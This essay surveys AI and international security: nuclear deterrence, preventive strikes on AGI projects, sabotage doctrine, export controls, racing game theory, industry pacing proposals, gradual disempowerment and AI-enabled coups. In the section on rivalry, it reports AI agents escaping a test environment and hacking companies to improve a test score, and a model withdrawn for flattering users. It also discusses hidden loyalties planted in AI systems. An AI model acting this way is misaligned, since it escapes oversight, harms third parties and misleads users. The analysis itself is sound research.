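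Missile defence is currently very limited. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target, according to the blog essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it would have about a 96% chance of stopping each one but would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that a decoy costs less than an interceptor, which gives the attacker an economic advantage.

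Fearon also points out that states can deliver nuclear weapons without ballistic missiles. Worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. He expects an effective shield would encourage rivals to find other routes, including smuggling. These options would preserve deterrence, but if states hid nuclear weapons near each other's cities, the world would be more dangerous in other ways.

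### Whether a lead in AI could outrun the defences

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, disputes the optimistic view in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). It accepts that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today, but argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about 90%. The country leading in AI could then build systems that are now far too expensive, and countries with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time.

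*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes a similar scenario. In peacetime, most of a country's nuclear weapons are in places an attacker knows, including the garrisons where Russia and China keep their missile trucks. The attacker would mainly have to find the few submarines at sea and intercept any missiles that survived the strike. The scenario includes thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space. The essay estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to put all this in place.

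Fearon's point that defenders have many possible countermeasures still stands, because these arguments concern how fast a defender could put them in place. A new fleet of submarines would take years, but sending missile trucks out of their garrisons would take very little time and no AI. The essay acknowledges that a country on high alert would be much harder to disarm. An attacker would therefore have to hide a vast military programme until it was ready and stay well ahead throughout, yet the essay puts the current American lead over China at about seven months.

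Winter-Levy agrees that speed is critical. If AI improves faster than governments can adapt their forces, he told 80,000 Hours, there could be periods when deterrence is weak. Some changes would also be hard to notice. For example, if the United States used AI to process satellite images it already had, China might not find out. He is confident in deterrence partly because political and military institutions move slowly, even when the technology doesn't. New systems would need testing, and commanders would have to change their plans.

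Both camps expect that attempts to protect deterrence will create new dangers. A country that doubts its weapons would survive an attack may keep more forces on alert or give its leaders less time to decide. It may also plan to launch its weapons on warning, before the incoming missiles land. That is risky because early-warning systems have produced several false alarms. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if AI improves its chances of success. He is more worried about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Deterrence could therefore prevent a deliberate attack while the risk of accidental war increased.

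The threat of retaliation also does not work well against people who have no territory to defend. Fearon expects the worst security effects of AGI to come from terrorists and small groups that learn to make biological or chemical weapons. He suggests that the United States and China could have a common interest in stopping them.

### When a government might attack anyway

Burdette and Demelash ask what would make leaders launch a preventive attack over AGI. In the RAND version of their study, which Clark (2025) summarises in *Import AI 430*, the answer depends on four variables.

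Leaders would first consider how large, fast and lasting the expected shift in power would be. They would then consider how well an attack or some other preventive measure would work, and what losses it would bring. They would also ask whether conflict with the rival was inevitable. That question covers more than invasion, because a stronger rival might make intolerable demands without using force.

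The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be rapid and the first country to develop it will stay ahead. The danger is smaller if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a country that falls behind then has time to catch up. Clark infers that the future of conflict over AI depends largely on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. An AI system that rapidly improved itself would make the beliefs that increase the danger more plausible.

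Burdette and Demelash conclude from three scenarios of preventive military action that war is unlikely, but that the owner of an AGI monopoly is the more likely attacker. The RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the comparison in terms of preventive attacks, while the working paper refers to preventive war. The difference matters because a government might sabotage a rival's project even if it would never choose a war.

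The variables suggest one explanation for why the leader would be more likely to attack. A state without AGI has to guess what a rival's system will do, and would be attacking an opponent that may soon be much stronger. The owner of AGI knows more about what it stands to lose, and its own systems might make an attack easier and more effective. Its monopoly gives it a clear advantage to protect. However, its target may still have nuclear weapons, so the owner would need to believe it could destroy the rival's project without starting a general war.

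Mueller argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs and expectations about AGI determine stability, whatever the technology can do. Brundage similarly warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

Doubt about whether a first strike would work restrains a government planning one, because it needs to be almost certain of success. But a government that fears such a strike may act on a much smaller probability, because it could lose everything if it is wrong. Fearon's technical arguments could therefore be correct and still fail to prevent a war if the country that feels threatened doesn't believe them.

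RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* finds that uncertainty could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Winter-Levy and Lalwani recommend that governments stop describing AI as a wonder weapon, since this could frighten rivals without giving anyone a real advantage.

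### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take the danger of dominance more seriously than Fearon does. They worry about superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that built it might dominate all others if it kept control of the technology, and everyone might suffer if it lost control. Either risk would give rivals reason to stop the project.

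Under mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, states would use sabotage to stop a rival's bid for dominance through AI. A state would begin by spying on the project, then escalate to covert cyberattacks, open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. The threat of escalation is meant to make the most severe attacks unnecessary, because a country that knows its bid would fail has little reason to make one. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that sabotage is relatively easy and that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

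The proposal addresses a weakness that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* identifies in the race to AGI. A country in a nuclear stand-off can survive by waiting, but in the paper's model of the race, waiting does nothing to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe. The decision to deploy AGI therefore doesn't depend on how bad the catastrophe would be. Sabotage would add a penalty specifically for the country that goes ahead.

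IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into testable claims. For the argument to hold, China must expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, and must be willing to sabotage the American project to avoid this. The United States must then back down under that threat rather than risk a third world war.

The first of these claims conflicts with Fearon's view of nuclear weapons. If China expects its nuclear forces to protect it even from a superintelligent rival, it has much less reason to sabotage the rival's project, and the threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on is much weaker. If it doesn't, it has a strong motive to act while those forces can still deter retaliation.

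The threat of sabotage may also fail as a deterrent, and states may then carry it out. In the single-round game that RAND published, the United States and China both do so. When the game's author, Philip Root, adds shared dangers such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology, he finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. This supports part of the case for MAIM, which relies on states fearing a loss of control as well as each other.

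### Credibility, thresholds and intelligence

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, assesses MAIM as a counterpart to mutual assured destruction. The comparison shows how much harder MAIM would be to operate, because it threatens a response to research rather than to nuclear attack.

A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed state's data centre over a training run is harder to believe than a threat to retaliate after losing cities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang try to make the threat more believable by including milder forms of sabotage. They also suggest building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be easier to keep limited.

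Secrecy makes the milder forms of sabotage less useful as a warning. If a company's training run fails and its engineers blame a software bug, the government won't take the failure as a reason to slow down. A state that wants its sabotage to deter has to reveal enough for the victim to understand the warning, which makes retaliation more likely.

Better security could remove the milder options. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A frightened government would have to accept its rival's progress or risk nuclear escalation.

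Burdette and Demelash instead recommend dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, because these would make a preventive attack harder. Hardening can therefore prevent war on their account but make it more likely under MAIM. Which effect is more likely depends largely on whether a rival that could no longer sabotage a project would give up or turn to missiles. Few leaders would risk nuclear war for a temporary delay, so giving up seems more likely, unless the rival expected to lose its nuclear deterrent.

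It is also unclear what should trigger sabotage. Unlike a nuclear explosion, a bid for AI dominance could look like ordinary product development. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, explain that nuclear technology is confined to a narrow field and needs facilities that outsiders can observe. Civilian and military AI, by contrast, are often functionally identical. If governments set the threshold too low, they would constantly be attacking commercial laboratories, but if they set it too high, they might act too late.

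The MAIM paper proposes that governments explain the ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a warning for the start of a war. Brundage suggests a firmer basis for penalties, in which countries agree on safety and security standards, check that everyone meets them, and punish violations. Penalties would start with trade measures and could include threats of force in extreme cases, such as an AI system that helped to spread weapons of mass destruction. He distinguishes these threats from a preventive attack because they would respond to a violation of a known rule. However, his proposal depends on countries reaching an agreement, which MAIM was meant to make unnecessary.

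Even with a clear threshold, a state might struggle to tell whether its rival had crossed it, because an improvement in software may leave no outward trace. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, perhaps carried out by AI systems that could confirm compliance without revealing commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe warn that monitoring AI would expose military and economic secrets, so the proposal depends on technology that both sides trust. Debs and Monteiro's result supports inspections, because better detection reduces mistaken wars, but Emery-Xu and colleagues show that evenly matched rivals might respond to what they learn by cutting back on safety.

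Some strategists prefer to rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend preparing to withstand whatever AGI brings without trying to win the race or slow it.

### Chip export controls

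Export controls fall between normal trade and attack. They destroy nothing, and a government can enforce them largely through its own laws and lift them if relations improve. But they can serve the same purpose as sabotage by denying a rival the computing power it needs for advanced AI. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, includes controls on advanced chips in the nonproliferation part of its strategy.

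The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and has tightened and loosened the limits several times since. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that by 2026 China was still only about seven months behind the United States. The controls did not stop Chinese progress, but nobody knows how much smaller the gap would have been without them.

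Controls can also make a later attack more damaging, as they did for Yandex after Ukraine's drone strikes. Destroyed chips are much harder to replace when nobody will sell new ones, even if the building can be repaired in months.

Restrictions could also weaken deterrence. If they work, they widen the gap in AI, and the country that is behind has more reason to fear domination. Monteiro and Debs's theory suggests that it might then fight to escape the restrictions. The risk would be greatest if the restrictions appeared permanent and the rival expected AGI soon. Publishing the conditions for lifting them would give the rival a reason to wait.

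Brundage suggests designing chips so that a coalition of states could disable them remotely if their owner broke agreed safety rules. This would be quicker than a sales ban and less violent than a missile strike. But the same mechanism could be used for sabotage, so buyers would need strong assurances about who could disable their chips and why.

### What strikes on data centres show

Iran's drone attacks on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and Ukraine's attacks on Yandex, show that armed forces can damage large computing sites with fairly cheap weapons. Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia for years without nuclear retaliation, which counts against the idea that any attack on a nuclear power's territory must lead to nuclear war.

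An attack on an AGI project would differ from Ukraine's drone attacks on Russia and Iran's strikes on American-owned buildings in the Gulf states. Ukraine was already at war with Russia, so its drones did not start a war, and Iran's targets were far from the United States. A Chinese attack on a data centre in Virginia, or an American attack on one near Beijing, would have to get through much stronger defences and could start a war between nuclear powers.

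Destroying a building might not stop the project either, because companies can keep copies of an AI model elsewhere and continue training at another site. The strikes on Amazon and Yandex interrupted services, which is easier than preventing engineers from resuming their research. An attacker would have to decide whether a delay of some months was worth the risk of war.

These attacks are poor evidence of preventive motives because they had no known link to AGI. Strategists' current recommendations are better evidence. In 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security, urged the US government to study whether it could stop China from reaching AGI first, if necessary by striking Chinese data centres. He wanted agencies to work out what intelligence would justify an attack, which targets to hit and how likely general war would be. William Hartung,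 an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said it would be the height of recklessness to strike data centres because of what they might do in future. Stokes's proposal isn't government policy, but it shows that people with experience of government are now willing to discuss preventive attack in public.

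## The view that resistance makes a dangerous technology safer

Most people who want to slow AI want far more safety rules, licences and international agreements, not missile strikes. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China, whose only limits are financial and physical. In March 2026 the White House told Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI. The existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson says is less than a senior researcher at a top laboratory earns.

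If a technology can cause a catastrophe by itself, people need time to make it safe. Suppose a company could build a dangerous system in two years but needs four to learn how to control it. Without resistance, the world would live with an uncontrolled system for two years. If resistance delayed the system by two years, the company would know how to control it by the time it was built, as long as the safety research continued at the same speed.

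Opposition can also shift the burden of proof to the developer. If a regulator can refuse permission, the developer has to produce evidence that its system is safe. When nobody has that power, critics have to show that the system is dangerous, and they may not be able to do so until it has hurt someone.

### How rivalry weakens safety

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that AI companies already cut corners because they compete. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did. Companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers only a few days or weeks. Better testing methods might explain part of the change, but Brundage doubts they explain all of it, because companies kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could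 easily have found. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

Leading companies expected to build extremely capable AI systems within months or years, but RAND researchers thought those companies were years away from reliably keeping out skilled state hackers. A thief could run a stolen model without its developer's safeguards.

These examples are stronger evidence of poor safety than of rivalry causing it, since companies without competitors also sell faulty products. But such faults can now do more harm. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

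Brundage thinks rival governments could agree on basic standards because neither the United States nor China would benefit if the other lost control of its AI. He wants them to act before a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed they needed one.

### Why winning the race might not help

A government might accept these risks if it thought losing the race would be worse. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind this fear are also reasons not to race. People who favour racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument.

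If both are true, an American project would threaten China's survival, and China would have a reason to attack before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this danger if China didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no Chinese project to beat. It could try to hide its own project, but the project would probably be too large. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

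The second danger is loss of control. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability. A sudden jump would also leave developers the least time to learn how to control the system, and losing control would be most dangerous with a system that could defeat every army.

Even if the system were well controlled, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government as well as foreign ones. An American victory might therefore destroy the democracy that supporters of the race want to protect.

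This argument works against anyone who expects a decisive advantage, but it is weaker against a government that expects AI to bring wealth and a moderate military lead, because such a project gives rivals less reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. They illustrate it with a payoff of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even far from perfect inspections could be enough. Inspectors would look for the enormous data centres that superintelligence is likely to need. Katzke and Futerman accept that finding them would become harder if developers could spread the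 work over many sites or use far fewer chips.

They also give an example in which restraint fails. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds the system despite the danger to humanity. An agreement would have to bring the chance of China building one below 10% to change that decision.

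### When both sides would slow down

Whether rivals can slow down together depends on how the danger compares with the benefit of being first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI first. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

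If its rival stays at the baseline pace, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of being first, but loses c. Neither country has a reason to break an agreement to go slowly if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

The table uses invented numbers. The winner gets 100, the loser gets 20, and a country that goes slowly while its rival accelerates has a 25% chance of being first. Accelerating alone is therefore worth 0.25 × 80 = 20, before subtracting c.

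| Shared cost of acceleration (c) | Both go slowly | Both accelerate | Only one accelerates | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 each | 50 each | 70 for the faster, 30 for the slower | Both accelerate |
| 30 | 60 each | 30 each | 50 for the faster, 10 for the slower | Both go slowly, or both accelerate |

When the shared cost is 10, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries accelerate although both would be better off going slowly. When the cost is 30, a country that trusts its rival to go slowly will do the same. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it will accelerate too, because going slowly would leave it behind without sparing it the shared cost.

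The payoffs also determine how much trust is necessary. A country should go slowly if the probability that its rival will do so is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c. This threshold is two in three when c is 30 and one in five when c is 100. A greater danger therefore makes cooperation easier, provided that both governments recognise it. In the model they always agree about the danger, but in reality one may think the other is exaggerating it.

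Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, any of which might bring AGI. A country can then punish a rival that breaks an agreement by accelerating from that point on. This threat can keep both countries at the slower pace even when the prize is larger than the danger, as long as AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and countries do better under careful development than in a permanent race. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because less time remains to carry it out. Governments that want an agreement therefore have a reason to make one early.

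### Technologies that people held back

People have given up promising technologies before, although some doubt that anyone would give up one with such large rewards. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone had reason to expect substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concern about harms that would not directly affect them. Researchers have so far investigated nuclear power, geoengineering and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines.

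Public opposition and accidents held back nuclear power. Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States increased construction costs tenfold, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. In some countries the restrictions have cost tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year. They also slowed progress in safety, because engineers had fewer plants to learn from.

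Geoengineering, which includes cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Climate scientists and activists have prevented most research on it. Opponents object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but AI Impacts points out that the evidence is missing because they have opposed even small experiments. Opponents of a technology can therefore demand proof of safety while preventing anyone from producing it. The taboo on this research also depended on a few people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold within two years.

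These cases show that people can forgo large gains for decades. They can't show how often that happens, because the project looks only for cases where it did. AI Impacts also doubts how tempted anyone was. Most of the benefits of nuclear power or a cooler climate would have gone to the public, whereas AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create.

Restrictions on AI may also have to meet a higher standard of success. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a country that builds fewer of them reduces its risk. But a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case restrictions that worked in most countries would not be enough. The project's selection rule also leaves out anyone who opposed a technology to protect their own position, so it provides evidence about ethical and public opposition but little about incumbents.

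### Calls to slow down from inside the industry

In 2026 some of the people building advanced AI began asking for ways to slow it. Axios reports that in June Anthropic called for a mechanism that could pause development worldwide. In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results.

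The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, because competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed in September with an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

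In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei also wanted federal law to require safety tests and let a regulator ban the release of models that proved too dangerous. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists another of Amodei's principles, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build ever better successors by themselves.

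OpenAI responded by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, it had already suggested measuring the pace of progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Around the same time, OpenAI released new versions of its Astra and Sol models. So the companies have accepted more scrutiny, and one has accepted a short delay, but they have not slowed down together. Amodei says only a law could make everyone comply.

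### Whether the companies are resisting as incumbents

AI companies are unusual incumbents. They hold power and income, but advanced AI is their own product, and they usually lose money by delaying it. Their employees fit the definition a little better, because automated research could take their jobs, although the letter doesn't mention this. Local opposition to data centres is a clearer example. It blocked or delayed at least 48 American projects in 2025, worth $156 billion by the count that Ferguson cites.

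A leading company could still gain from a slowdown that preserved its lead, or from rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. Shortly before the letter appeared, Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, according to the blogger Simon Willison. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so a crackdown would mostly hurt companies that are behind. China called the pacing proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

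A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its statements. Anthropic delayed its model within two weeks of a stock-market listing that raised $81.3 billion, when it had good reason to show investors fast growth. But a six-week delay is a small sacrifice, and the company continued its smaller-scale research.

### What a slowdown could make worse

Sarah Kreps objects that delay prolongs the period when governments can only guess at each other's abilities. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply unsure of each other. The comparison only partly supports her, because nuclear weapons already existed in those years and their arrival had not ended the uncertainty.

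Kreps recommends tracking chips and energy use so that rivals know about each other's progress. This would reduce misunderstandings in both slow and fast races, and governments would have more time to set it up in a slow one, so her argument supports openness more convincingly than speed. She admits that a state that opens up could lose out to one that stays secret. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is only a few years away, the period of uncertainty would be much shorter than she had in mind, even with a delay of a year or two.

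Cotton-Barratt's worry, that a temporary pause could lead to more explosive progress afterwards, is harder to answer. Companies can collect chips and ideas while they aren't training their largest models. If the available computing power doubled every year, a two-year pause could end with a training run four times larger than the last one before it. Developers would have skipped the intermediate models they could have learned from. Anthropic's delay has a mild version of this problem, since Amodei expects research done during the delay to make up for some of the lost time.

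A speed limit would avoid much of this danger, because developers would still build each new generation, only more slowly. Governments that had imposed a complete pause could lift it in steps. Even an abrupt restart might be worth the risk if researchers had used the pause to solve important safety problems, but a pause spent mainly waiting would be hard to defend.

Another risk is that only cautious developers will stop, leaving the most powerful systems to the people who worry least about them. A government can prevent this within its own country by making every company follow the same rules. In 2026 the US government showed that it had some of the necessary power. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models.

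No government can make a foreign rival stop in this way, and American officials fear that China would take the lead if the US slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this would slow China too. Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and they keep up partly by training on American models' outputs and using methods that American companies have already tested. Without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from. Limits on American computing power would reduce the American lead but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

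This is a good reason to think the United States could slow down somewhat without waiting for a treaty. It doesn't justify a long halt by one country, because Chinese companies would eventually catch up with the last American model and could then continue by themselves.

### Slowing everyone or hurting one rival

A restriction is less likely to cause a conflict if it also binds the country that imposes it and leaves the balance between rivals roughly unchanged. If both sides obey a limit on the pace of development, any power shift is also more gradual, which leaves more time to bargain. Chip export controls and the sabotage that MAIM relies on slow only one side, so they can cause the decline that makes a state consider war. Attacks can also make a rival harder to monitor, since some have driven weapons programmes into secrecy.

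The same rule can still affect two countries differently. If the United States and China each agreed not to train any model larger than their own current largest, the United States would keep its lead, so China would have little reason to accept unless it received something in return. If both stopped at the United States' current level, China could catch up, so the United States would probably refuse. Either arrangement would also need inspections, because China is unlikely to slow its own companies based only on a promise from Anthropic or OpenAI.

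## The view that incumbents will take the technology over

A government that can't trust its rivals to slow down may try to take control of the technology. Governments and large companies are well placed to do this, because companies have money and existing customers, and governments can write laws, seize property and use force. People who hold this view expect incumbents to end up owning any transformative technology, and worry about how much power incumbents would gain from it.

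An incumbent that refuses a technology loses out if a rival adopts it. Suppose a company earns 100 a year and would earn 90 if it adopted a new technology, because the technology replaces some of its own products. If it refuses and a rival adopts, it will earn only 40. The company should adopt if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that a rival will. A legally protected monopoly can safely refuse, but a company with several capable rivals usually can't. No world government protects states from their rivals, so they should have the same incentive to adopt AI.

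A ruler who owns a technology also has less reason to fear that it will help others replace him, as the tsars feared industry would. But other countries might find an AI project more threatening if a government ran it than if a company did.

### Why those who resist may lose out

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without anyone planning it. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies need workers, and workers spend their pay on things they want, so the economy broadly produces what people want. If AI did most of the work, this link between what people want and what the economy produces would weaken.

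Competition would drive the change. A company whose staff check every decision would be slower than one that leaves decisions to AI. Companies can copy an AI system using only computing power, whereas training a human expert takes years. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but face few equivalent costs for AI. If people expected machines to take over a skill, fewer would learn it, which would make automation even more attractive. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that anyone who resists these pressures will eventually lose out to competitors who give in.

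To illustrate how long this might take, suppose companies that keep people in charge begin with nine times the sales of companies that let AI decide, and grow by 3% a year. Even if no manager changed her mind about automation, the automated companies would catch up in about 33 years if they grew by 10% a year, and in under ten if they grew by 30%.

The argument is weaker where incumbents face little competition. Doctors with a legal monopoly on prescribing can refuse to automate for a long time, and so can a state whose nuclear weapons protect it from conquest. A government can also make all its companies keep people in charge, so that none gains by automating first.

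Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken such rules, as tobacco companies did for decades. They also expect governments to loosen the rules for fear of falling behind other countries. The tobacco example only partly supports their view, because many governments eventually restricted smoking. But a delay of decades might be too long if people were losing the power to regulate in the meantime.

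### The checks that depend on human labour

Governments also depend on people to pay taxes, serve in the army and run the administration. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. Rulers who needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights.

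Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey him. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. An automated force might not refuse orders in this way, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it began.

Oil states offer a partial precedent. A government that lives on oil revenue needs less from its citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues fear that taxes on AI profits would have the same effect. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from citizens' work. However, Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and relies on human police and soldiers.

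Sharing the profits of AI would protect people's incomes but might not protect their influence. If most citizens lived on government payments, the government would gain more power over them just as it stopped needing their taxes. People might then be richer than today but have much less say over how society developed. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs because AI businesses could outbid them for land and energy.

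Incumbents could lose control too. Politicians might rely on AI systems to draft, interpret and carry out laws, and end up holding office without understanding the decisions made in their name. Kulveit and colleagues therefore disagree with the simpler view that whoever takes over AI will keep the power it brings. They consider permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe, and they say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it.

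### How a few people could use AI to seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster and more deliberate danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who want to seize a state have always needed many others to help, or at least not to resist. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group could seize power without most of these people.

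Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems openly loyal to him. Someone inside an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the government and army later adopted. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

The people best placed to use AI to stage a coup already run powerful institutions, such as governments, armies and AI companies. But institutions are also the main defence, because courts, legislatures and rival companies can demand to see how someone is using AI. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to test their systems for hidden loyalties and make them refuse to help with a coup. They also want several parties to have access to the most capable systems, so that no group gets far ahead of those who might stop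 it.

A government takeover of AI would therefore make it harder for a company's executives to overpower the state, but easier for the head of government to overpower everyone else. Katzke and Futerman raised the same concern about a national project to build superintelligence. That danger would depend largely on whether the legislature and the courts could inspect the project without the leader's permission.

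This research relies on reasoning about what coups require, since nobody has yet seized a state with AI. It is more persuasive about motive than timing. Ambitious leaders have attempted coups throughout history, but AI systems would have to be very reliable before anyone could safely replace an army with them.

### When established firms adopt a technology

Established companies don't always take over a new technology, but the economist David Teece explained in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) that an inventor usually needs complementary assets, such as factories, sales staff and repair services, to make money from an invention. The British company EMI introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s but lacked the sales and service network that American hospitals needed. General Electric had one, and it overtook EMI within a few years.

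An incumbent is therefore likely to absorb a technology if newcomers need something the incumbent owns, but it is in trouble if the technology makes its assets worthless, as streaming did to Blockbuster's video rental shops. AI laboratories needed enormous amounts of money and computing power, which the largest technology companies had. Microsoft took a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. These deals gave the investors a share of the profits, but the laboratories still control their models.

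A company may also fail to adopt a technology because its own staff disagree. *Internal Disagreement and Disruptive Technologies* models a firm with two divisions, one that would lose from a new technology and one that would gain. The division that doesn't get its way resents the decision and puts in less effort, so the firm suffers whether or not it adopts the technology.

The table applies the model to invented numbers. The firm is worth 120 if it keeps its old technology and nobody resents the decision. Each division can make the firm bear some share of the division's loss or missed gain.

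| Old division's loss from adoption | New division's gain from adoption | Share the firm bears (old, new) | Firm's value if it adopts | Firm's value if it refuses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 80%, 20% | 113 | 116 | Refuses a profitable technology |
| 15 | 20 | 50%, 50% | 117.5 | 110 | Adopts a profitable technology |
| 15 | 11 | 20%, 80% | 113 | 111.2 | Adopts an unprofitable technology |

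The firm makes the same choice as it would without conflict when both divisions can do equal harm, but it may adopt too little or too much when one can do more harm than the other.

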